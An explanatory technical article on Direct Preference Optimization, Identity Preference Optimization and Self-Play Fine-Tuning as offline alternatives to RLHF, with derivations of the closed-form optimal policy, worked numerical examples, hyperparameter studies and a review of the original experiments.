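# DPO, IPO and SPIN: Fine-Tuning Language Models on Fixed Data Without Reinforcement Learning

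## The preference-learning problem and its closed-form solution

Developers first train a large language model on a very large corpus to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At that stage, the model will often continue a question with more text of the same kind instead of answering it, so turning it into an assistant takes further training. One standard part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

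Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) replace the reinforcement-learning step with a supervised loss, which ordinary gradient descent can lower using stored examples. DPO and IPO learn from a fixed set of compared answers. SPIN learns from a fixed set of example answers worth imitating, which it contrasts with answers the language model produced earlier. All three start from the fact that the best solution to the RLHF problem has an exact formula.

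### The RLHF pipeline

A language model gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a distribution over actions given a situation is called a *policy*, and language-model researchers use the same term for the model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard training method back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. The method has three stages.

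**Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and train the model to make those responses likely by minimising the average of −log π(y|x). This loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the one the demonstrations came from. A frozen copy of the resulting model is usually the *reference policy*, π_ref, in later stages.

Teaching a model by imitation requires someone to write each good answer, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Comparisons also include examples of what to avoid, which demonstrations lack. Lambert attributes a large part of what RLHF adds to this negative feedback and to its being applied to whole responses rather than single tokens.

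**Reward modelling.** The fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater, or sometimes another language model, picks the better one. The prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l form a *preference pair* (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser").

To turn choices into scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

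p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced IPO, that such a reward is an Elo score, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. In their account, the probability comes from the choice of rater, so 88% means that 88 out of 100 people in the relevant population would choose the first response. The assumption can fail, because raters as a group may favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce those choices.

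The reward model r_φ is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises the average over the pairs of

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

which is ordinary logistic regression on the question "which of these two won?". If human preferences do follow Bradley-Terry, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. The rewards themselves are less well determined. Since only differences enter the loss, adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes nothing. Practitioners have used this freedom to shift the rewards to an average of zero, which, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, is meant to give a reward function with lower variance. The same freedom turns out to matter a good deal later on.

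**Reinforcement learning.** The last stage looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts from the dataset and responses from π itself. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π || π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It equals zero when the two policies agree and is positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the reference. Azar and colleagues write τ for it, and the SPIN paper λ.

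According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty serves two purposes. First, it keeps the policy near the responses the reward model was trained on, because the model is accurate only there. Without the penalty, the policy can find bad text that the reward model scores highly, a failure known as over-optimisation. Second, it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Implementations typically apply the penalty token by token, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes. This is easy to do because the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

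This stage uses reinforcement learning because the policy affects the expected reward through the responses it samples, which are strings of discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass back through sampling. The usual method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). At each step, PPO samples responses from the current policy and scores each one with r_φ(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It then raises the probability of tokens that led to better scores than expected, and clips the update so that the policy cannot move far in one step. A separate network, the critic, estimates the expected score, or baseline, so PPO needs four large models: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists newer algorithms that estimate the baseline without a critic, including GRPO and RLOO. These still sample from the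 policy throughout training.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant paradigm for fitting language models to human preferences. But RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

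### Offline, online, on-policy and iterative

A good part of the debate about DPO and its relatives turns on where the training responses come from, and the vocabulary is slippery.

*Offline* training uses only responses and labels collected beforehand. *Online* training keeps adding responses from intermediate versions of the model, with fresh feedback on them. *On-policy* is a narrower term for responses sampled from the current version of the model. *BPO* (2024), a paper on online preference training, warns against treating "online" and "on-policy" as the same. For example, if a run keeps collecting responses but still trains at step 500 on those the model gave at step 100, the run is online, but those older responses are off-policy. Reusing old responses reduces sampling but works less well as the gap between the old policy and the new one widens. *Humanline* (2025) uses "online" for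 both online and on-policy, and "offline" for both offline and off-policy, and notes that this usage is common in the literature.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalizes the contrast between offline and online preference learning. In the offline case, an initial policy π₀ generates every response, and the raters' feedback is used to fit one reward model and one final policy. The results of the fit therefore can't change which responses raters see. In the online case, the responses at round t come from π_t, which already reflects feedback from earlier rounds. In both cases, the KL penalty measures distance from π₀, not from the previous round's policy. SPIN instead updates its reference policy every round.

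*Iterative* training sits between the two. The current model generates a large batch of responses and is trained to completion on that fixed batch. The updated model then generates a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

Ordinary RLHF with PPO combines offline and on-policy learning. Developers often collect the human comparisons once, before the reinforcement learning starts, so that part is offline. But PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns from responses that the current policy has just written, which the reward model scores in place of human raters. Offline responses, by contrast, may come from a policy very different from the model being trained. Azar and colleagues use a separate symbol, μ, for the policy that produced them. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on summarising forum posts, the human comparisons were of summaries written by a different, though similarly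 trained, model.

Offline training is attractive because it avoids the constant sampling and labelling that, according to *Humanline*, make online methods slow and often unstable. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) adds that evidence that offline algorithms suffice would open a simpler path to alignment. Whether they suffice is an empirical question that the formula below cannot settle.

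### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt and suppose for the moment that the reward of every response is known. The objective then pulls in two directions. Putting all probability on the highest-scoring response maximises the first term and may incur a heavy penalty, while copying the reference costs nothing and gains nothing. The optimum is a reweighting of the reference:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

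Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Dividing by the sum of these products, the partition function Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The result is older than DPO, and the appendix of Azar and colleagues contains a short proof. It needs no calculus. With the prompt left out of the notation:

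1. Divide the objective by β and gather both terms in one sum: J(π)/β = Σ_y π(y) [r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].
2. Write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β) and merge the logarithms: J(π)/β = Σ_y π(y) log[π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].
3. The numerator inside the logarithm is exactly Z times π*(y), by the definition of π*. Pull out log Z, which does not depend on y: J(π)/β = log Z + Σ_y π(y) log(π*(y)/π(y)).
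4. The remaining sum is minus a KL divergence. Therefore J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is β log Z. The reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF can therefore be seen as an attempt to bring the policy close to the target distribution π*, with closeness measured by KL divergence.

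The optimum π* depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. As β grows without limit, π* approaches the reference, and as β shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward response (or responses, if there is a tie) among those the reference can produce. A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

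The proof also holds for any fixed score r of prompts and responses that does not depend on the policy being optimised, so one formula can support three methods. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry reward. IPO uses the probability that a response would be preferred to a random draw from the data-generating policy μ. SPIN uses a score that separates demonstrations from the model's own output. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) derives SPIN from the same formula, with λ in place of β.

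To illustrate the reweighting, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, where A is the most likely under the reference model and C has the highest reward.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

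At β = 1, the weights are 0.5·e⁰, 0.3·e¹ and 0.2·e², which sum to Z ≈ 2.79. Dividing each weight by Z gives the optimal policy. Its expected reward is 1.35 and its penalty is 0.32, for a total of 1.03, which equals log Z, as in the proof. The obvious alternatives score lower. Staying at the reference gives an expected reward of 0.70 with no penalty, and always answering C gives a reward of 2 with a penalty of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, for a total of 0.39. Halving β halves the penalty for a given KL divergence from the reference, so the optimal policy moves further away. Its expected reward rises to 1.76, and its KL divergence nearly triples to 0.92.

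### Why the formula cannot simply be used

Z is easy to compute for three responses, but for a language model it is a sum over every string the model could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of exactly 100 tokens, which is too many to enumerate.

Z(x) can be estimated from samples, because it is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference model, but the exponential makes the estimate unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, so one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by e^10, or roughly 22,000. The average then depends almost entirely on rare, high-reward responses that a modest sample will probably miss. Rafailov and colleagues say that the estimation takes a lot of computation even when a fitted reward model is available.

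Even if Z were known, sampling from π* would still be intractable. Z would give the optimal probability of any complete response, but a model generates responses one token at a time. Choosing each token with the right probability would require summing the weights of all possible continuations of every candidate token, which is the same kind of intractable sum at every step. A cruder approach is to draw N responses from the fine-tuned model and return the one with the highest reward. This improves quality, but every query then requires N full generations, which Rafailov and colleagues judge impractical even for moderate N.

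### From the policy back to the reward

The way out is to read the formula in the other direction. Take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

For any given response the first term is cheap, since each model can compute the probability of a text it is shown. The troublesome sum has not gone away, but it now sits alone in a term that depends only on the prompt. Compare two responses to the same prompt and it drops out:

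r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ is therefore σ of the right-hand side, which contains two policies and no partition function.

The *implicit reward* of a response under any policy π is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The *log-ratio gap*, h, is log(π/π_ref) for the preferred response minus log(π/π_ref) for the rejected one. At the optimum, the reward difference between the two responses equals βh.

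In the table's example, the reference and the β = 1 policy are enough to recover the reward difference between C and A. The log-ratio is log(0.529/0.2) ≈ 0.973 for C and log(0.179/0.5) ≈ −1.027 for A. The gap is 2, which is the true reward difference, and under Bradley-Terry it corresponds to an 88% chance that a rater picks C over A. The β = 0.5 policy has a log-ratio gap of 4, which multiplied by β also gives 2. The implicit rewards at β = 1 are both lower than the original rewards of 2 and 0 by log Z ≈ 1.027, and the two implicit rewards alone don't determine the original level.

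Losing the level does no harm. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. The reward model's training loss already left this amount undetermined, because raters' choices cannot reveal it.

DPO skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly, so that the preference probabilities implied by the policy's log-ratios agree with the recorded choices.

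### What "closed form" means here

"Closed form" means that the optimum of the penalised objective has an explicit formula. DPO, IPO and SPIN each use this formula to design a loss, not to calculate the best policy outright. They then train the policy by gradient descent on that loss over a finite sample.

A trained model can differ from the closed-form policy for several reasons. The true reward is unknown, and a dataset records only a limited number of choices by particular raters. Azar and colleagues note that their closed-form policy can't be applied when only sampled preferences are available, so they choose a parametrised policy and improve it by repeated gradient updates, even in a toy problem with three possible actions, where the optimisation runs for 18,000 steps. The formula is also derived by optimising over all probability distributions, but training can reach only those the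 network can represent, and Chen and colleagues caution that these may not include the ideal solution. Finally, the formula for the best policy doesn't show how far a partly trained one will stray on responses that are missing from the data.

The methods differ in the data they use and in when the model generates responses. DPO and IPO are fully offline, while SPIN is only partly offline. SPIN's demonstrations never change and it collects no new human labels, but between rounds the latest model generates a new response to each prompt, and these serve as the rejected responses in the next round.

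| Method | Data it takes | When it samples from the model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts | Throughout the reinforcement-learning stage |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Never during training; the stored responses may come from the reference policy or from another model |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Never during training; the stored responses come from a data-generating policy μ |
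| SPIN | Demonstrations | Once per round, before that round's training begins |

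## Direct Preference Optimization: reward learning turned into a loss on the policy

In RLHF, the reward model learns by logistic regression to predict which of two responses a rater chose. DPO keeps that regression and changes where the rewards come from. For the best policy π*, the reward difference between two responses equals β times the log-ratio gap h, so under Bradley-Terry the probability of the recorded choice is σ(βh). Nobody knows π*, so Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy π in its place and look for the π that makes the recorded choices most probable. Taking minus the logarithm of that probability and averaging over the preference pairs gives the DPO loss:

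L(π) = average of −log σ(βh),

with h now computed from the trainable policy.

The same network now generates text and provides rewards through its log-ratios to the reference, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The substitution also works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to these rankings by treating each one as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each choice compares responses to the same prompt, so the partition function Z(x) cancels every time.

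The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty term. DPO never samples from the policy during training, so it never measures KL(π || π_ref). The penalty enters the loss only through the form of the implicit reward, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for the two stored responses have moved from the reference model's.

### Why the substitution excludes no class of rewards

At first sight the substitution looks restrictive. An implicit reward is β times the log of a ratio between two probability distributions, so it has to satisfy

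Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1,

because the terms of the sum are the policy's own probabilities. Most reward functions fail this condition. The earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 gives a sum of 2.79.

Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues shows that the restriction costs nothing. Call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function f(x) of the prompt. As noted earlier, equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The policy does not change because f(x) multiplies every response's weight and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β). The theorem states that every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the form β log(π/π_ref). The proof is short:

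1. Take any reward r and let π_r be its optimal policy. The inverted formula gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Subtract β log Z(x). This amount depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is equivalent to r.
3. What remains is β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which has the required form.

In the example, subtracting log Z from each reward makes the sum equal 1, and the three terms in the sum are then the probabilities of the optimal policy.

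Each class contains only one reward of the required form. If two such rewards, with policies π and π′, differed by f(x), then π′ would equal π times exp(f(x)/β). Both policies sum to 1 over all responses, so that factor must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. The sum-to-1 constraint therefore fixes the level of DPO's rewards, which an ordinary reward model leaves undetermined.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that PPO's gradient can have high variance unless it includes a substitute for β log Z(x). Earlier work either trained a value network to estimate that term or subtracted the score of a human-written answer. DPO needs neither because it fixes the level of the reward.

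The theorem assumes β > 0 and a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability. Like the closed form, it allows π to be any distribution, including ones that a real network could not represent.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, turn the subtitle around: a reward model, they argue, secretly learns the rater's own distribution over responses. Suppose a rater has an implicit distribution p* and prefers A to B with probability p*(A)/(p*(A) + p*(B)). This is Bradley-Terry with log p* as the reward. Putting log p* into the closed form shows that DPO's optimum is proportional to

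π_ref(y) · p*(y)^(1/β).

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so if the rater's distribution makes one response twice as probable as another, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is multiplied by about 1,000. The formula matched the results on a one-dimensional toy problem at β values of 1, 4 and 16.

DPO can produce outputs that nobody likes when the data combine the choices of people with different tastes. In one simulation, one rater liked iced coffee and another liked hot coffee, and the dataset did not record who made which choice. A model trained as if one person had made all the choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoyed. The separate Bradley-Terry reward model used in RLHF makes the same assumption, so DPO inherits this weakness from RLHF.

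### One training step

For each preference pair in a batch, a step goes as follows:

1. Append each response to the prompt and run both texts through the policy and the frozen reference. Each network returns the log-probability of every response token given the tokens before it. Neither network generates any text.
2. Add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, leaving out the prompt. This gives four totals, one for each response under each network.
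3. For each response, subtract the reference total from the policy total to get its log-ratio. Then subtract the rejected response's log-ratio from the preferred one's to get h.
4. Compute −log σ(βh).
5. Average over the batch and update the policy by gradient descent. The reference stays as it was.

Since neither the reference nor the data ever changes, developers can compute the reference totals once, before training starts.

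Here is an illustrative pair partway through training, with β = 0.1:

| Response | Log-probability under policy | Log-probability under reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −57 | −60 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Rejected | −52 | −50 | −2 | −0.2 |

The gap is h = 3 − (−2) = 5, so βh = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622, the preferred response has a 62% chance of being chosen over the other under the implicit rewards, and the loss is −log 0.622 ≈ 0.474. If the policy started as a copy of the reference, every pair began with h = 0 and a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693, so training has already reduced the loss on this pair.

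Yet the policy in the table is still e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. The reference was e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely, and the reduction lowers the loss. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) shows this by splitting h into the policy's own log-ratio between the two responses (here −5), which training can alter, and a constant set by the reference (here +10). A policy can therefore rank a pair correctly by implicit reward and still be more likely to generate the rejected response.

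### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(−βh) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

Gradient descent moves against this, so the update pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(−βh) sets how hard it pushes. (The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues prints this factor with the two responses swapped, but the main text has it right.)

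In the example, the weight is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.378, the probability under the current implicit rewards that the wrong response wins. At the same β, a pair with h = −50 gets a weight of 0.993, and a pair with h = +50 gets 0.007. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit rewards order wrongly and gives little weight to those the policy has already learned.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the language model degenerate. They tested a baseline called unlikelihood training, which maximises log π(y_w|x) and minimises log π(y_l|x). When they asked the trained model to summarise forum posts, it repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this objective can always improve by making a rejected response even less likely, long after the policy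 has learned to avoid it. Each such update also changes parameters that the model uses for other text.

This baseline removes the reference as well as the weight, because π_ref enters the gradient only through σ(−βh). *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) helps to separate the two effects. It removes the reference but keeps the sigmoid, so a pair's weight still shrinks as the policy learns it. The experiment started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The starting model scored 7.57, the version without a reference 12.84, and DPO 16.25. A shrinking weight was therefore enough to prevent collapse in this case, and the reference improved the result further. The reference also kept answers shorter,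 with an average length of 359 for DPO and 745 for the version without it.

The weight approaches zero but never reaches it. When raters always agree on a pair, the loss keeps falling as h grows, however large h gets, which causes the overfitting that IPO addresses. Because the loss depends only on the gap, h can also grow while both responses become less likely.

### What β does

As in RLHF, a smaller β moves the optimum further from the reference. For example, matching an 88% preference requires h = 20 at β = 0.1 but only h = 4 at β = 0.5.

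Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 elsewhere, with hardly any tuning. *β-DPO* (2024) describes 0.1 as the typical setting and finds DPO sensitive to the choice. To measure this sensitivity, Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4. For the Mistral model, the table also shows the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly, separately for the implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities.

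| β | Mistral: score | Tulu 2: score | Mistral: implicit reward correct | Mistral: policy probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | n/a | 44% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 72% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 74% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 75% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 75% | 61% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output | 77% | 70% |

The best values of β were five to ten times lower than the usual 0.1, but slightly lower values damaged both models. The last two columns show that the gap in the worked example also appears in real data. At β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward ordered 72% of pairs correctly, while ordering them by the model's probabilities did no better than chance. Lowering β narrowed the gap but caused extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability on average,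 and answers generally grew longer as β fell.

β also reflects how noisy the raters are. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive Bradley-Terry by supposing that a rater perceives each response's reward plus random noise from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The usual formula fixes the scale of that noise at 1. If the scale can vary, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out, then the β in the DPO loss is the price of KL divergence divided by the noise scale.

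β also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training h = 0, so the derivative of the loss with respect to h is −β/2, and a tiny β produces tiny updates. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a fixed learning rate with plain stochastic gradient descent. The KL divergence from the reference peaked at 0.83 per token for β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. For β below 0.002 the policy hardly moved, even though the theoretical optimum was further from the reference. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as AdamW, hide part of this effect, but Kruzhilov still found it with AdamW at very small β. Runs with almost identical loss curves could also differ several-fold in KL divergence, so comparing loss values is a poor way to choose β.

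### Choosing the reference

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the supervised fine-tuned model generates the responses, serves as the reference, and is the starting point for training. According to *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), a widely used setup freezes a copy of the starting model as the reference unless it is given a separate one. So if training starts from a pretrained model with no fine-tuning, that model becomes the reference by default.

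Developers often want to reuse a public dataset, though, and the model that wrote its responses may be unavailable. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses alone and use the result as the reference. If the dataset's responses are very unlike what the reference would write, the comparisons cover text that the policy seldom produces. The extra fine-tuning is meant to reduce that mismatch. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that others recommend the same step when the pairs come from another model, but reports experiments both with and without it.

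A stronger model can also serve as the reference, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues raised their Mistral model's best score from 16.25 to 20.25 by using a more capable model built on the same base. That reference scored 20.55 by itself, so the trained model nearly matched it. With the much stronger Llama 3 70B as the reference, which scored 34.40, the Mistral model reached only 15.37. For Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, the Llama 3 reference helped slightly and the Mistral reference hurt performance. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference needs to resemble the model in training, but two starting models are weak evidence for a general rule.

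### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled one, the model had to continue an IMDb film review in a positive tone, given its first two to eight tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and formed all six pairs from each four, for a total of 150,000 pairs. A sentiment classifier picked the more positive text in each pair. Since the classifier defined the true reward, they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference.

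The experiment consisted of 22 training runs. DPO used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, PPO used target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the remaining runs covered simpler baselines. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Since that version didn't have to learn a reward, its shortfall must have come from the optimisation. The result is good evidence that minimising the DPO loss can produce a strong solution to the RLHF problem on a small task. It is weaker evidence about PPO, because PPO's performance depends heavily on tuning.

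The second task was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The starting model was the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's was much less affected. Further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone brought no significant improvement, so DPO's gain came from contrasting them with rejected ones.

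To check GPT-4's judgments, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, compared summaries. They preferred DPO at temperature 0.25 to PPO at temperature 0 in 58% of 272 judgments. The margin of error would be about six percentage points if the judgments were independent, but it is probably somewhat wider because most pairs of summaries went to two people. GPT-4's choices depended on the wording of its prompt. It chose DPO 54% of the time when told to look for a concise summary, but 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better. The second result would have made PPO the winner. The main results use the first prompt because the judgments it produced matched the human ones more closely overall.

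The same two policies then summarised news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, which neither had trained on. DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO. DPO's lead did not come from more data, since PPO had trained on additional Reddit posts without preference labels. Still, both methods lost to the reference summaries far more often than they won, and one new dataset is a narrow test of generalisation.

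The third task was single-turn dialogue, using an Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply. An unknown language model had written the replies, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred ones to obtain a reference model. Of the methods that needed only modest computation, only DPO produced answers that beat the dataset's preferred replies, as judged by GPT-4. It also did as well as or better than picking the best of 128 answers with a reward model, which takes a lot of computation.

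This task has no proper comparison with PPO. The team tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia-2.8B. This more likely reflects a failed training run than the limits of PPO. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute, reasoning that both methods optimize the same reward. Later comparisons with more carefully tuned PPO were less favourable to DPO.

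GPT-4 was also the only judge of the dialogue results, and one published example shows how it can err. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred reply was "11", and GPT-4 chose that as correct.

The DPO paper trained models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. DPO's performance on dialogue declined slightly late in training. The paper raises the possibility that this was a form of over-optimisation, but its experiments could not confirm or rule that out.

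## Identity Preference Optimization: a bounded target for each pair

In October 2023, Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed IPO to remedy DPO's overfitting to pairs on which the raters all agree. Their loss gives every recorded choice the same finite target, h = 1/(2β), and penalises a policy as much for overshooting it as for falling short.

*IPO: Your Language Model is Secretly a Preference Classifier* (2025) uses the same initials for an unrelated method, which takes preference labels from a language model's own likelihoods instead of from human raters.

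### An objective built on win probabilities

RLHF converts comparisons into rewards and then maximises the rewards. Azar and colleagues skip the conversion and start from p(y ≻ y′|x), the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. Their general objective, ΨPO (the Greek letter psi, then "preference optimisation"), is to maximise

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′|x))] − β KL(π || π_ref).

Here y is sampled from the policy π, y′ is sampled from μ, the policy that generated the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of a probability. The objective favors responses that are likely to be preferred over responses like those in the data, and Ψ determines how much a given preference probability counts. Averaging over y′ gives each response y a fixed score, so the closed-form solution applies with that score in place of the reward.

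If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ to the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), reproduces RLHF and DPO. Under that model, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant that doesn't affect the best policy.

Setting Ψ to the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, gives IPO. The score of a response is then its average win rate:

w(y) = average of p(y ≻ y′) over y′ drawn from μ.

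*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) draws the opponents from π_ref instead, which is the special case where the reference policy wrote the data.

IPO therefore doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it still reduces each response to one number. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin. With uniform μ, every response has an average win rate of 0.5, so the best policy under IPO is the reference policy.

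Some later papers apply Ψ to the wrong quantity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) presents ΨPO as a loss in which Ψ acts on βh, with −log σ(βh) for DPO and (βh − 1)² for IPO. But in ΨPO, Ψ acts on a preference probability that doesn't depend on the policy being trained. IPO is named for its choice of Ψ, the identity function, which if applied to βh would give a straight line with no minimum. The paper's IPO formula also puts the target at h = 1/β, twice the correct value, which is equivalent to running IPO at half the stated β. *SLIME* (2026) restates the objective correctly.

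### Preferences that look unanimous

The log-odds function is steep near 0 and 1. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9933. Azar and colleagues question whether such a small gain near 1 should be worth as much as a much larger gain near 0.5. At a win probability of exactly 1, the log-odds are infinite, so the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy then assigns zero probability to the losing response, whatever the value of β.

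Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples can make them look that way. If 80% of raters would choose the first response, five raters will all choose it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With a single label, every pair looks unanimous. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect one or at most a few labels per pair in many practical situations.

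They also prove that the problem occurs in a simple case, where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Minimising the DPO loss then drives the gap on every training pair to infinity for any β > 0. A larger β can slow this growth but does not change the limit. Real networks share parameters between pairs, and developers stop training after a limited number of steps, so actual gaps stay finite. But the length of training then partly determines how far the policy moves, which β was meant to control.

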